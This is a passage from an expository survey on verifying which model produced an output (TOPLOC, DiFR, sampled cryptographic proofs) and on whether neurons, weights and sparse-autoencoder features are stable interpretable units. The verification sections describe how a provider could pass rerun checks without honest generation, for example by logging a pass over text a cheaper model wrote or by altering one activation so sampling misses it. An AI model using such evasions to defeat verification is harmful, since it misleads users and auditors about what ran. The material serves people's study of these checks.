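3. Count how many exponents differ. Where they agree, take the difference between the mantissas, the remaining digits of each number.
4. Reject the log if more than 38 exponents differ, if the mean mantissa difference is above 10, or if the median is above 8.

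These thresholds are for bf16, the 16-bit format most models run in. Its mantissa has seven bits, so the largest possible difference is 127.

Ong and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, INTELLECT-1 and Gemma 2 9B on two types of GPU with three attention implementations. At most 28 of 128 exponents differed in honest runs. At least 125 differed when a text was checked against the wrong model, and at least 67 when a hidden instruction to praise tacos was added. They report 100% accuracy, but this isn't an independent test because they chose the thresholds from the same error statistics. The gap between 28 and 67 does leave some room for error in the thresholds. They acknowledge that small changes to the weights from light fine-tuning are harder to detect.

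The fingerprint is about 1,000 times smaller than a full log of the final layer. Keeping only 128 of 4,096 activations makes it 32 times smaller, and recording only one in every 32 tokens makes it 32 times smaller again.

### Activation-DiFR: a random projection

Activation-DiFR, one of the two methods in the paper by Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the whole activation vector instead of selecting its largest entries:

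1. From a shared random seed, provider and verifier generate the same matrix $P$. It has $k$ rows at right angles to one another, each as long as the activation vector, whose length is $D$.
2. The provider computes the activation vector $a$ and stores $f = Pa$, which has only $k$ entries.
3. The verifier reruns the model, obtains its own vector $\hat a$ and computes $\hat f = P\hat a$.
4. The score for the token is the distance between the two fingerprints:

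$$d = \lVert f - \hat f \rVert_2$$

5. The verifier clips extreme scores, averages over a batch of tokens and rejects the log if the average exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

The projection works because random projections roughly preserve relative distances (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). On average, the projection multiplies squared distances by $k/D$, so vectors that are farther apart usually have fingerprints that are farther apart too. The experiments used values of $k$ up to 64, while $D$ is 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B.

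To calibrate the threshold, Karvonen and colleagues measured how much scores normally vary between honest runs of each model, on A100 and H200 GPUs and with the model on one GPU or split over four. They then made deliberate changes, such as using 4-bit weights or storing the attention cache (the keys and values) in 8-bit numbers. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, each on 2,000 prompts with answers of up to 512 tokens.

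Each result is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The numbers in brackets use only thresholds with fewer than 1% false alarms, rescaled so that chance is again 0.5. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest of the three models.

| Tokens averaged | 4-bit weights | 8-bit attention cache | Wrong sampling seed |
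|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 (0.666) | 0.921 (0.512) | 0.848 (0.508) |
| 2 | 0.9997 (0.985) | 0.951 (0.571) | 0.858 (0.507) |
| 4 | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.984 (0.700) | 0.866 (0.507) |
| 16 | 1.000 (1.000) | 1.000 (0.998) | 0.867 (0.506) |

The paper's main claim, that two output tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999, matches the 0.9997 in the second row. The last column gives a reason to prefer the bracketed numbers. A wrong sampling seed changes which tokens the model samples but not how it computes activations from them, so the activations are correct and a good test should score about 0.5. The ordinary AUC is around 0.86, probably because the honest runs mix GPU types and each altered run uses only one. The bracketed numbers stay near 0.5. By that stricter measure, two tokens give 0.985 for 4-bit weights, and four give perfect separation.

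Researchers disagree about whether TOPLOC can detect quantisation. Ong and colleagues say that it detects changes of precision without error, but the supporting experiment compares 16-bit with 32-bit arithmetic, and they concede that the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit runs is small. Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC's single global threshold misses quantisation. In their experiments, however, TOPLOC's scores detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly from a few tokens once the threshold is calibrated as it is for Activation-DiFR. The misses therefore seem to come from the fixed thresholds, not from a lack of information in the 128 activations.

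Activation-DiFR still needs less data than TOPLOC. To detect the 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999 on Llama 3.1 8B, it needs 0.31 bytes per token, compared with 0.63 for TOPLOC. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the provider using an A100 and the verifier an H200, it needs 7.25 bytes per token, compared with 32 for TOPLOC.

### Checking without rerunning the model

Both methods need a verifier who has the weights and can run them. In *VeriLLM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) object that this brings back a trusted party. In their design, machines in a decentralised network rerun one another's work and submit sampled activations, and the system is secure as long as most machines in the network are honest. They estimate that checking takes about 1% of the computing resources needed for generation. That looks optimistic compared with an estimate cited by Karvonen and colleagues, that processing a finished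 text is often three to five times as fast as generating it. A rerun would then take 20% to 33% of the resources needed for generation.

A cryptographic proof can make rerunning the model unnecessary, but a complete proof is very slow to produce. Ong and colleagues estimate that zkLLM, which proves every step of the computation, would take about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

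*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking a random sample of the steps instead. The protocol relies on commitments, short codes that fix a long list of numbers in advance. The provider can't change the numbers later, but can reveal any one of them and prove that it was at a given position in the list.

1. After training, someone publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
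2. For each query, the provider runs the model and sends the output together with a commitment to the execution trace, meaning all the activations.
3. The verifier replies with a random number. It selects a path that starts at one output entry, moves to one of the activations that feed into it, and continues back to the input.
4. The provider reveals the activations on the path, everything that feeds into them and the weights in between.
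5. The verifier recomputes each activation $\tilde a_j$ on the path from the revealed inputs $\tilde a_i$ and weights $w_{ij}$, and rejects the answer if any of them fails to satisfy

$$\tilde a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,\tilde a_i\Big)$$

where $\phi$ is the layer's nonlinear function. In practice the equality needs a small tolerance for rounding. One advantage over a full rerun is that each check starts from the logged inputs, so errors from earlier layers don't build up.

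For Llama 2 7B, the costs compare with those of zkLLM as follows.

| | Sampled trace | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's extra time | about 6 milliseconds | 388 seconds |
| Size of proof | about 3.4 MB | 183 kB |
| Verifier's time | 12 milliseconds | 2.4 seconds |

The protocol's speed depends on several assumptions. The published commitment must be to the right weights, and the architecture must be public. Models with clearly different outputs must have clearly different activations, and a few samples must be enough to reveal the difference. Anchuri and colleagues prove that, if the last two assumptions hold, the protocol catches a provider who runs another model and honestly commits to that model's trace, except with a small, bounded probability.

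To test the conditions, they compared the chat version of Llama 2 7B with its base version on 25 token sequences. The average difference grew from about 0.013 in the first block to 0.267 in the last. They also tried to forge traces by gradient descent, and none of 3.5 million sampled paths came within 0.37 of the true activations. This evidence is indirect because the experiments measure distance from the true model's activations, which the verifier never has. The verifier can check only whether the revealed numbers are consistent with each other.

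A provider can exploit that difference by changing a single activation in a layer and computing everything after it correctly, so that only one step of the trace is wrong. If the layer has 4,096 activations, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of including the changed one, and the verifier would need about 2,800 paths for a 50% chance of catching the change in a single query. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave protection against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem. They suggest using the protocol for audits with many queries and for providers who face heavy penalties if caught. The protocol also reveals some weights and activations to the verifier, which a company with a secret model may not accept.

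### What a match proves

A match between a log and a rerun shows that the weights could have produced these activations on this text, but not that the model wrote the text. Someone could write an answer by hand, run the claimed model over it once and log the activations, and the log would pass every rerun test. Karvonen and colleagues call this the difference between reconstructability and generation authenticity. A provider could save money this way by letting a small model write the answers and running the large one over them afterwards. Karvonen and colleagues argue that having to run the correct model removes the incentive to cheat, but the provider would still save some money if a pass over finished text is several times cheaper than generation.

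This matters when the log is supposed to be evidence of what a model did, but not when it records activations on human-written prompts, because nobody claims that the model wrote those prompts.

Their other method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of tokens. Many inference engines pick a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. If the verifier knows the seed, the noise is known too, and the choice is almost fully determined. For temperature $T$ (the setting that controls how random the choice is), model scores $\ell_i$ and noise $g_i$, the method measures how far the provider's token $t^*$ fell short of the verifier's winner:

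$$\delta = \max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

In honest runs, over 98% of tokens match and have $\delta = 0$. A handwritten answer would fail quickly unless its tokens happened to match those selected with the sampling noise. Because matching tokens provide little information about the forward pass, Token-DiFR needs about 300 tokens to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, while Activation-DiFR needs two. Token-DiFR also requires the provider's sampling code and seed, except with greedy decoding, which uses no noise.

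A mismatch can also have causes other than different weights. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same weights at the same precision gave an average $\delta$ of 0.06 when Hugging Face's code produced the text and vLLM's code checked it. Quantising the weights to 4 bits within vLLM gave only 0.05. (Both averages leave out tokens that the verifier's sampling filters excluded.) Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main honest set for this model, so the verifier partly decides what counts as normal variation. When they audited five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, two had high scores, probably due in large part to an older chat template, the fixed text that surrounds each message. In a researcher's own logs, folded weights or a mislabelled recording point could cause a similar false alarm.

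Even a perfect match leaves some weights undetermined. A fingerprint of the final layer doesn't depend on the unembedding matrix, which the model applies afterwards. It also doesn't depend on the embeddings of tokens that never occur in the text, or on experts that the router never chose. Testing more texts covers more of these tokens and experts. But no number of final-layer fingerprints will show that someone has reordered an MLP's neurons along with their weights, whereas a log of the neuron activations would.

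## Does each neuron, attention head or single weight have one function?

When a log passes a rerun test, the value labeled "layer 12, MLP neuron 305" almost certainly came from that neuron's weights. Analysts then usually assign the neuron a function, such as detecting French text, and expect it to perform that function on every input. This can only work if the neuron is a distinct unit in the model's own arithmetic, and only some logged values correspond to such units.

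### Which values have preferred axes

The function $g$ gives an MLP preferred axes, called a privileged basis. For example, suppose two neurons have the sums $(1,-1)$, which ReLU turns into $(1,0)$. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives $(1.41,\,0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$. The results differ, so rotating the axes of an MLP's neurons changes what the model computes.

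The residual stream lacks such axes by design, because modules reach it only through matrices. Let $R$ be any rotation. Rotating the stream and adjusting the reading matrix to match leaves every neuron's sum as it was:

$$(W_{\text{in}}R^{\top})(Rx) = W_{\text{in}}\,x$$

The matrices that write to the stream are multiplied by $R$ in the same way. A rotation preserves length, so it doesn't affect RMSNorm's scaling once the gain is folded into the next weight matrices. LayerNorm treats only the direction of the mean differently from the others. Entry 305 of the stream could therefore become a mixture of hundreds of entries without changing the model's predictions.

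Attention heads are somewhere in between. Each head has its own softmax, which makes it a definite unit, but rotating its queries and keys together leaves their dot products unchanged. One entry of a query is thus no more special than one entry of the stream. (In models that encode word order by rotating pairs of entries, only rotations within those pairs are free.)

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the axes matter in Llama 3.1 8B. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units, called a circuit, that can make a verb agree with its subject, as in choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". To test a circuit, they set all units outside it to their average activations and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits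 made of entries of the MLP's output, which is in the stream's coordinates. They hypothesize that the preferred axes explain this difference, and the hypothesis fits the arithmetic well.

### Stream entries that stand out anyway

The researcher Tim Dettmers found that some entries of the stream in real transformers have values up to 20 times as large as those of any other entry. If the stream's axes were arbitrary, a feature would instead spread over all of them, with roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size in each of the $d$ entries, or about 3% for a stream of 1,280 entries.

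In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the residual stream's 1,280 entries exceeded 6 in magnitude at least once in a test batch of 131,072 tokens. They also measured kurtosis, which rises when a few values are far larger than the rest. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and should be about 3 for a stream with arbitrary axes. The real stream's kurtosis was far above 3, but after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3.

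They then went through the suspects:

- **LayerNorm.** They replaced it with a normalisation that treats all directions alike, and the outliers remained.
- **Rounding.** They rotated the finished model, and its loss hardly changed.
- **A need for special axes.** They trained new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the modules. These models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their streams was about 3.

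When all modules shared one rotation, the outliers reappeared inside the modules. When each module had its own rotation, they nearly disappeared.

The remaining candidate was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales each weight's update by a running average of that weight's own gradients, treating each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues did not reach a firm conclusion about it. In a follow-up, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice, once with Adam and once with plain gradient descent with momentum, which has no preferred axes. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) went above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero without it, though the second run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They call this conclusive, which is a strong claim to base on one tiny model trained on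 children's stories. But *From Attention to Activation* (2024) adds a different kind of evidence for their conclusion. Its optimiser, OrthoAdam, computes Adam's averages along rotated axes, which effectively eliminates the outliers.

*S2D* (2026) reviews such results and concludes that the extreme magnitudes are mostly artefacts of optimisation and not functionally necessary. That is plausible for training, since models trained without them do equally well, but deleting them from a finished model can still harm it. *BERT Busters* (2021) reports that disabling a few outlier dimensions, less than 0.0001% of the parameters, significantly disrupted six models of the BERT family. The effect varied in four other transformers, including GPT-2. An unusually large entry in an activation log may well matter, but its size is not evidence that it represents one particular thing.

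### Three features on two neurons

An axis can have more than one meaning even if the model has preferred axes. Suppose a model represents French text, digits and legal terms with only two neurons. It gives French the direction $(1,0)$, digits $(0,1)$ and legal terms $(0.6,\,0.8)$, all of length 1. Later modules read each feature by taking the dot product of the activations with its direction.

| Present in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | French reading | Digits reading | Legal reading |
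|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Digits | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Legal terms | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| French and digits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

Neuron 1 is polysemantic because it responds to two unrelated features, French and legal terms. Readings for absent features, such as the 0.6 for legal terms in a purely French text, are interference. A later neuron with a threshold of 0.9 can remove this interference as long as only one feature is present. This fails in the last row, where a French invoice registers as a legal document more strongly than a real legal document does.

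The false alarm is rare if the features are rare. If French and digits occur independently, each at 1% of positions, the false alarm occurs at about one in 10,000 positions.

Three directions at 120 degrees to one another work better where entries can be negative, as in the residual stream. Each feature then gives a reading of $-0.5$ for the other two, and a ReLU removes these negative readings without a raised threshold. Neurons with a ReLU can't use this arrangement because their activations are never negative.

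To someone with only the log, an activation of 0.8 on neuron 2 could mean a legal term or a faint digit. The value on neuron 1 would help show which, but an analyst who looks up one neuron at a time won't see it.

### Neurons with a clear role, and neurons without

The least compute-intensive way to look for a neuron's role is to project its weights onto the vocabulary. This means multiplying the neuron's weight vector by the unembedding matrix, as if the vector were the final state of the stream, to get a score for every token. *Flash Interpretability* (Davies, 2025) did this for all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B in under eight seconds on one graphics card. Each Llama neuron has two reading rows, and the paper used the one that doesn't pass through $g$. Neuron 1,442 of layer 26 scored highly for "dog", "puppy" and the word for dog in other languages. With the prompt "My favourite animal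 is", clamping this neuron to strongly negative values reduced the probability of "dog" to zero, and clamping it to strongly positive values raised the probability above 0.9.

The top tokens of the "California" neuron, number 313 in layer 32, include Sacramento and LA, but strongly negative values of the neuron raised the probability of "California" to about 1 after "I live in". One explanation is that a neuron's reading row and writing column can have opposite signs. In that case, if the neuron's other factor is positive, the neuron would normally make "California" less likely when the stream already points toward it. Projecting the reading row alone would then identify the topic correctly but get the direction of the effect wrong.

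The method also finds neurons that only partly fit. The best match for "Dumbledore" was a neuron for "wizard". When Davies clamped that neuron, the model talked about wizards but never about Dumbledore. Sherlock Holmes, however, had his own neuron. Davies takes the wizard neuron as a case of superposition that his method can't resolve. More generally, searching 458,752 neurons for the best match to a chosen word will turn up some striking examples even if most neurons have no clear role, and Davies doesn't estimate how many have one. Clamping a neuron at an arbitrarily high value shows that it can push the model towards dogs, but not that it responds only to dogs.

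Arora and colleagues started from the model's behaviour instead. They put 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" to the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and used gradients to estimate each neuron's contribution to the answer. Neuron 8,079 of layer 23 contributes to naming a capital. They could change the top answer from the capital to the state (for example, "Austin" to "Texas") in most of the questions by scaling this neuron's activation to between zero and twice its usual value.

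On the Dallas question, 257 neurons had high contributions. The researchers picked out by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer in five of the six cases, usually in the expected way. When the "Texas" group was suppressed, for instance, the model named capitals of other states. But the "say Austin" group includes a neuron that an automatic labelling system had described as responding to words ending in "un", and a neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Both neurons help with this question, but someone who had seen only this question would have labelled them wrongly.

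In the subject-verb circuits, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results, which is about as few units as sparse autoencoders need. This is good evidence against the common belief that neurons are useless for tracing a computation. But a small circuit shows only that few neurons matter for one task, and each of them may also be used in other tasks.

There is less evidence on attention heads. In *Further investigation of attention superposition*, Jermyn, Olah and Conerly trained a toy model with fewer heads than the attention patterns it had to imitate, and found a geometry much like that of superposed features. So one head can take part in several patterns, and one pattern can be spread over several heads.

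### Training a transformer whose weights are mostly zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, approached the problem from the other end. These OpenAI researchers trained models in which each neuron has only a few connections, so that spreading a concept over many neurons is expensive. The procedure is simple:

1. After each Adam step, keep the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. A weight at zero still receives updates, so it can come back.
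2. Start with all weights and lower the permitted number over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains.
3. At most points in the network, also keep only the largest quarter of the activations.

The models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 tasks, each a simple choice between two continuations, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model (the ordinary kind, with mostly nonzero weights) of similar loss.

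In the quote circuit, one neuron in the first MLP is active on both types of opening quote, and another is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the quote and the second to copy its type. The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them.

Sparser models predict text worse than denser ones with the same number of parameters. To match a dense model's capability, a sparse one needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, partly because graphics cards are built to multiply full blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect such models ever to match the capabilities of the leading models. Even in sparse models,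 many concepts in harder tasks are spread over several nodes that also do other things.

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits don't reflect the model's true computations. A test that leaves the rest of the model in place avoids this problem.

### Testing weights one at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, built such a test. For a single MLP weight, their pipeline works as follows:

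1. Set the weight to zero, run the model over a body of text, and record how much the prediction changes at each token.
2. Show the most affected places, with eight tokens on either side, to a language model. It writes up to 100 candidate descriptions, each a short Python function that returns true or false for any token.
3. Zero the weight everywhere except where the description is true. The share of the lost performance that returns is the *recovery*.
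4. Do the reverse, restoring the weight only where the description is false. The share that returns now is the *inverse*.
5. Score the description by

$$\text{score} = \min(\text{recovery},\; 1-\text{inverse})$$

A weight passes if it scores 0.75 or more and its description is true at no more than half of all tokens. Without that limit, a description that is always true would get a perfect score. A random description that is true at half the tokens would score about 0.5.

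One weight in a sparse model by Gao and colleagues is described as "the token is *import* or *from*". Removing the weight changes the average loss by only 0.00042, but restoring it just at those two words recovers all of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovers none.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested this model and three others. Drori had trained two of them, one sparse and one dense, with the same architecture on simple stories. The third was Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model with 70 million parameters. The percentages cover only nonzero weights.

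| Model | Same text | New text | Reliable over ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column is the most trustworthy. On the sparse models, 85% to 90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted when the text changed, compared with only 47% on Pythia-70m, so many of Pythia-70m's passes were luck. (The preprint's abstract gives 12% to 31% for the sparse models, which doesn't match any column.) Drori's two models make the fairest comparison, because the other two differ in training data as well as sparsity, and short rules about tokens probably suit Python code. The absolute rates changed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, but the order of the four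 models stayed the same.

So even under favourable conditions, most nonzero weights don't have a short, reliable description. Some weights fail because the descriptions mostly check a token or its immediate neighbours. One weight in the quote circuit scored $-0.98$ when the description could use only the current token and $0.83$ when it could look back up to eight tokens. A weight that matters whenever the text is about a person would fail even if its role were consistent. A description that passes shows when a weight matters, but doesn't establish what the weight does.

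The weights can also show that a neuron's label is too simple. In Drori's sparse model, neuron 2,461 of layer 1 appears to detect speech verbs such as "whispered" and "announced". Of its 20 most influential reading weights, six respond to speech verbs and seven to punctuation. Three lower the neuron's activation on verbs like "thought" and "believed", one lowers it on "would" and "could", and the other three respond to narrower patterns. Several of these descriptions do not reach the passing score, so the grouping is partly a matter of judgement.

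### Do dense models lack such units, or does the test use the wrong axes?

The near-zero rate for Pythia-70m shows that its single weights are poor units. It doesn't show that the model has no good ones.

One reason is that weights in the dense models have smaller effects. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights that change the loss by at least 0.0001 pass reliably. The dense models have hardly any weights with so large an effect, and the Pythia sample had none. Drori's sparse model has only about 2% of its weights left, so his dense model has about 50 times as many, and each tends to affect the loss less. A weight with a perfectly consistent role could therefore fail because its effect is so small that it is hard to tell from noise.

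The axes are a more basic problem. A reading weight connects one stream entry to one neuron, and only the neuron has preferred axes. One could rotate Pythia-70m's stream, leaving the direction of the mean alone, and get a model with the same predictions in which almost every reading weight is different. The pipeline would then be testing different weights in what is functionally the same model. Sparse training removes this freedom, because rotating the stream would fill in the zeros. The rotated copy of a sparse model would make the same predictions and presumably fail the test. (The models of Gao and colleagues can't be rotated in this way, since the step that keeps only the largest activations acts on each entry separately.)

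However, better axes would help only up to a point. The French example has three features but only two neurons, so no rotation can give each feature its own axis. Even if someone found the right direction for every feature, the connections between features would still have to pass through a stream with fewer dimensions than features. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread argues that this forces the connections into superposition too. If so, dense models may have meaningful units that don't correspond to single weights, rotated or not.

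Gao and colleagues found some direct evidence that a dense model can contain a unit that isn't visible along its own axes. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. In the sparse model, one entry of the stream represented the type of quote. When they changed it from double to single and translated the change into the dense model's activations, that model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both models were small, and the sparse one was trained to match the dense one, so the translated direction may not be one that the dense model would use on its own.

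## Are the features found by sparse autoencoders stable units?

A dense model may have units that don't line up with any of its axes, and sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for finding them. If the directions an autoencoder finds are units of the language model, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find them too. Researchers test this by training autoencoders that differ only in their random seed, keeping the language model, the training text and its order fixed.

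### Comparing two dictionaries

Feature 305 of one autoencoder has no particular relation to feature 305 of another, because the order of features, like that of neurons, is arbitrary. Researchers therefore compare the features' directions by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

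The simplest comparison takes each feature's nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, but several features can then claim the same neighbour. Suppose that all directions lie in one plane, and that the first dictionary has features at 40 and 90 degrees and the second at 0 and 60. Both features of the first are nearest to the one at 60 degrees, with similarities of 0.94 and 0.87, and nothing matches the one at 0. A one-to-one assignment has to use every feature, so it pairs 40 with 0 (similarity 0.77) and 90 with 60 (0.87). Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write the average similarity under the best such assignment $M$ of $n$ features as

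$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|a_i\cdot b_j|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert}$$

A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best assignment without trying them all.

Counting shared features also requires a threshold on cosine similarity, usually 0.7. Two random directions in a stream of 768 entries almost never reach 0.15, so a match at 0.7 isn't luck. The matched features can still differ, because a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, which leaves about half of each vector's squared length perpendicular to the other vector. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average cosine, the share of features above 0.7 and the share that pass a stricter test. These measures can give quite different impressions of the same two dictionaries.

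### Changing only the autoencoder's seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched features once by encoder row and once by decoder column. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders trained on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features each, shared 42% of their features. Two trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features still had no partner in any of the other eight.

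Some of these orphans had clear descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. So a single autoencoder probably misses many features that a person would find meaningful.

The fraction of features shared across seeds fell when the dictionary was larger or more features could be active at once, and rose with longer training. It was also lower for TopK autoencoders, which keep the $k$ largest feature activations and set the rest to zero, than for ReLU autoencoders trained with a penalty on the sum of activations.

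*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier, more reassuring report. It found similar features across seeds in ordinary ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 small. The type of autoencoder probably explains much of the conflict. Dictionary size can't be the main reason here, although Paulo and Belrose also point to the smaller dictionaries of earlier work. The dictionaries of Braun and colleagues started with 46,080 features, and about 26,000 stayed in use in the one they analysed most closely, so they were not much smaller than the 32,768 on Pythia.

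In the same experiments, sparse autoencoders trained only to preserve the model's output probabilities were the exception. Their runs agreed only when training also penalised changes to the activations of later layers. Many different dictionaries preserved the outputs about equally well, so the model's behaviour may not be enough to settle which features are real.

Song and colleagues argue against the pessimism and report an average similarity of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language model activations. But many features could still fail to match with that average. For example, if 60% of features matched at 0.95 and the other 40% at 0.575, the average would be 0.80, but 40% of features would fail a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also found TopK far more consistent than the ReLU type, but in a synthetic test where they gave the TopK autoencoder the true number of active features, which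 nobody knows for a language model.

Autoencoders can also learn matching features because they share an initialisation. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that all autoencoders in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which probably helped another team match features between neighbouring layers. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that archetypal SAEs, which tie each feature to examples from the training data, appeared stable because of shared initialisation.

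### Which features come back

A single percentage doesn't help someone who has one particular feature in a log. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature is to reappear. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 features of which 64 are active per token. For every feature of one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder column with a cosine of at least 0.7:

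$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other autoencoders with a match for feature } i}{95}$$

A feature counts as stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The average $\hat p_i$ was about 0.75. This is higher than the 42% on Pythia partly because the looser criterion here doesn't require the encoder rows to match.

| Type of autoencoder | Active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
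|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several levels of sparsity, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. The ReLU type is the most stable but reconstructs the stream worst. More training doesn't remove TopK's instability, since its share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

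The unstable features matter much less than their number suggests. A stable feature was active on 0.44% of tokens on average and an unstable one on 0.18%. Given the shares in the table, roughly 38 of the 64 features active on a typical token are stable and three are unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues also deleted features from the reconstruction, taking out four unstable ones for every stable one to make up for the difference in use. This ratio overcorrects somewhat, because four unstable features are active more often in total than one stable feature. Even so, the explained variance hardly changed when they deleted unstable features and fell substantially when they deleted far fewer stable ones. The effect on the model's loss followed the same pattern when they put the altered reconstructions back into the stream. Stable features therefore account for most of what the autoencoder reconstructs.

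Stable and unstable features also differ in content. Typical descriptions of unstable features were "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" and words containing "cran", while those of stable features included the phrase "so as to" and reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones.

### One plane divided in two ways

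An unstable feature can be missing from the second dictionary because the second autoencoder failed to capture something, or because it represented the same thing with different directions. A small example shows how the latter can happen.

In this example, autoencoders A and B each have three features in the same plane within the stream. A's features are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and B's are at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. All six have length 1, and their activations can't be negative.

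| Vector in the plane | Log with A | Log with B |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,\,0)$ | A1 = 1 | B1 = 1, B3 = 1 |
| $(0.5,\,0.87)$ | A1 = 1, A2 = 1 | B1 = 1 |
| $(-0.5,\,0.87)$ | A2 = 1 | B1 = 1, B2 = 1 |

Both runs find the same plane, and both dictionaries reconstruct every vector in it exactly. Yet no feature of A has a cosine above 0.5 with any feature of B, so all six features would count as unstable.

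Whether one set of directions gives a sparser code than the other depends on the training data. If most vectors lie along A's directions, A needs fewer active features, and training should favour it. If the vectors are spread evenly around the plane, the two sets are equally sparse, and which one training finds depends on the random seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues deliberately built a similar case, using synthetic data with 32 dimensions and 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. In GPT-2, the decoder columns of unstable features were also concentrated in fewer directions than those of stable ones, and the main directions from one run accounted well for the unstable features of other runs.

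This is evidence that an unstable feature can belong to a reproducible subspace, but in GPT-2 that subspace has far more than two dimensions. Its effective dimension (a count that gives weak directions less weight) was about 60% of the stream's 768, or roughly 460, compared with 80% for stable features. We therefore learn little about a feature from knowing that it lies in this subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

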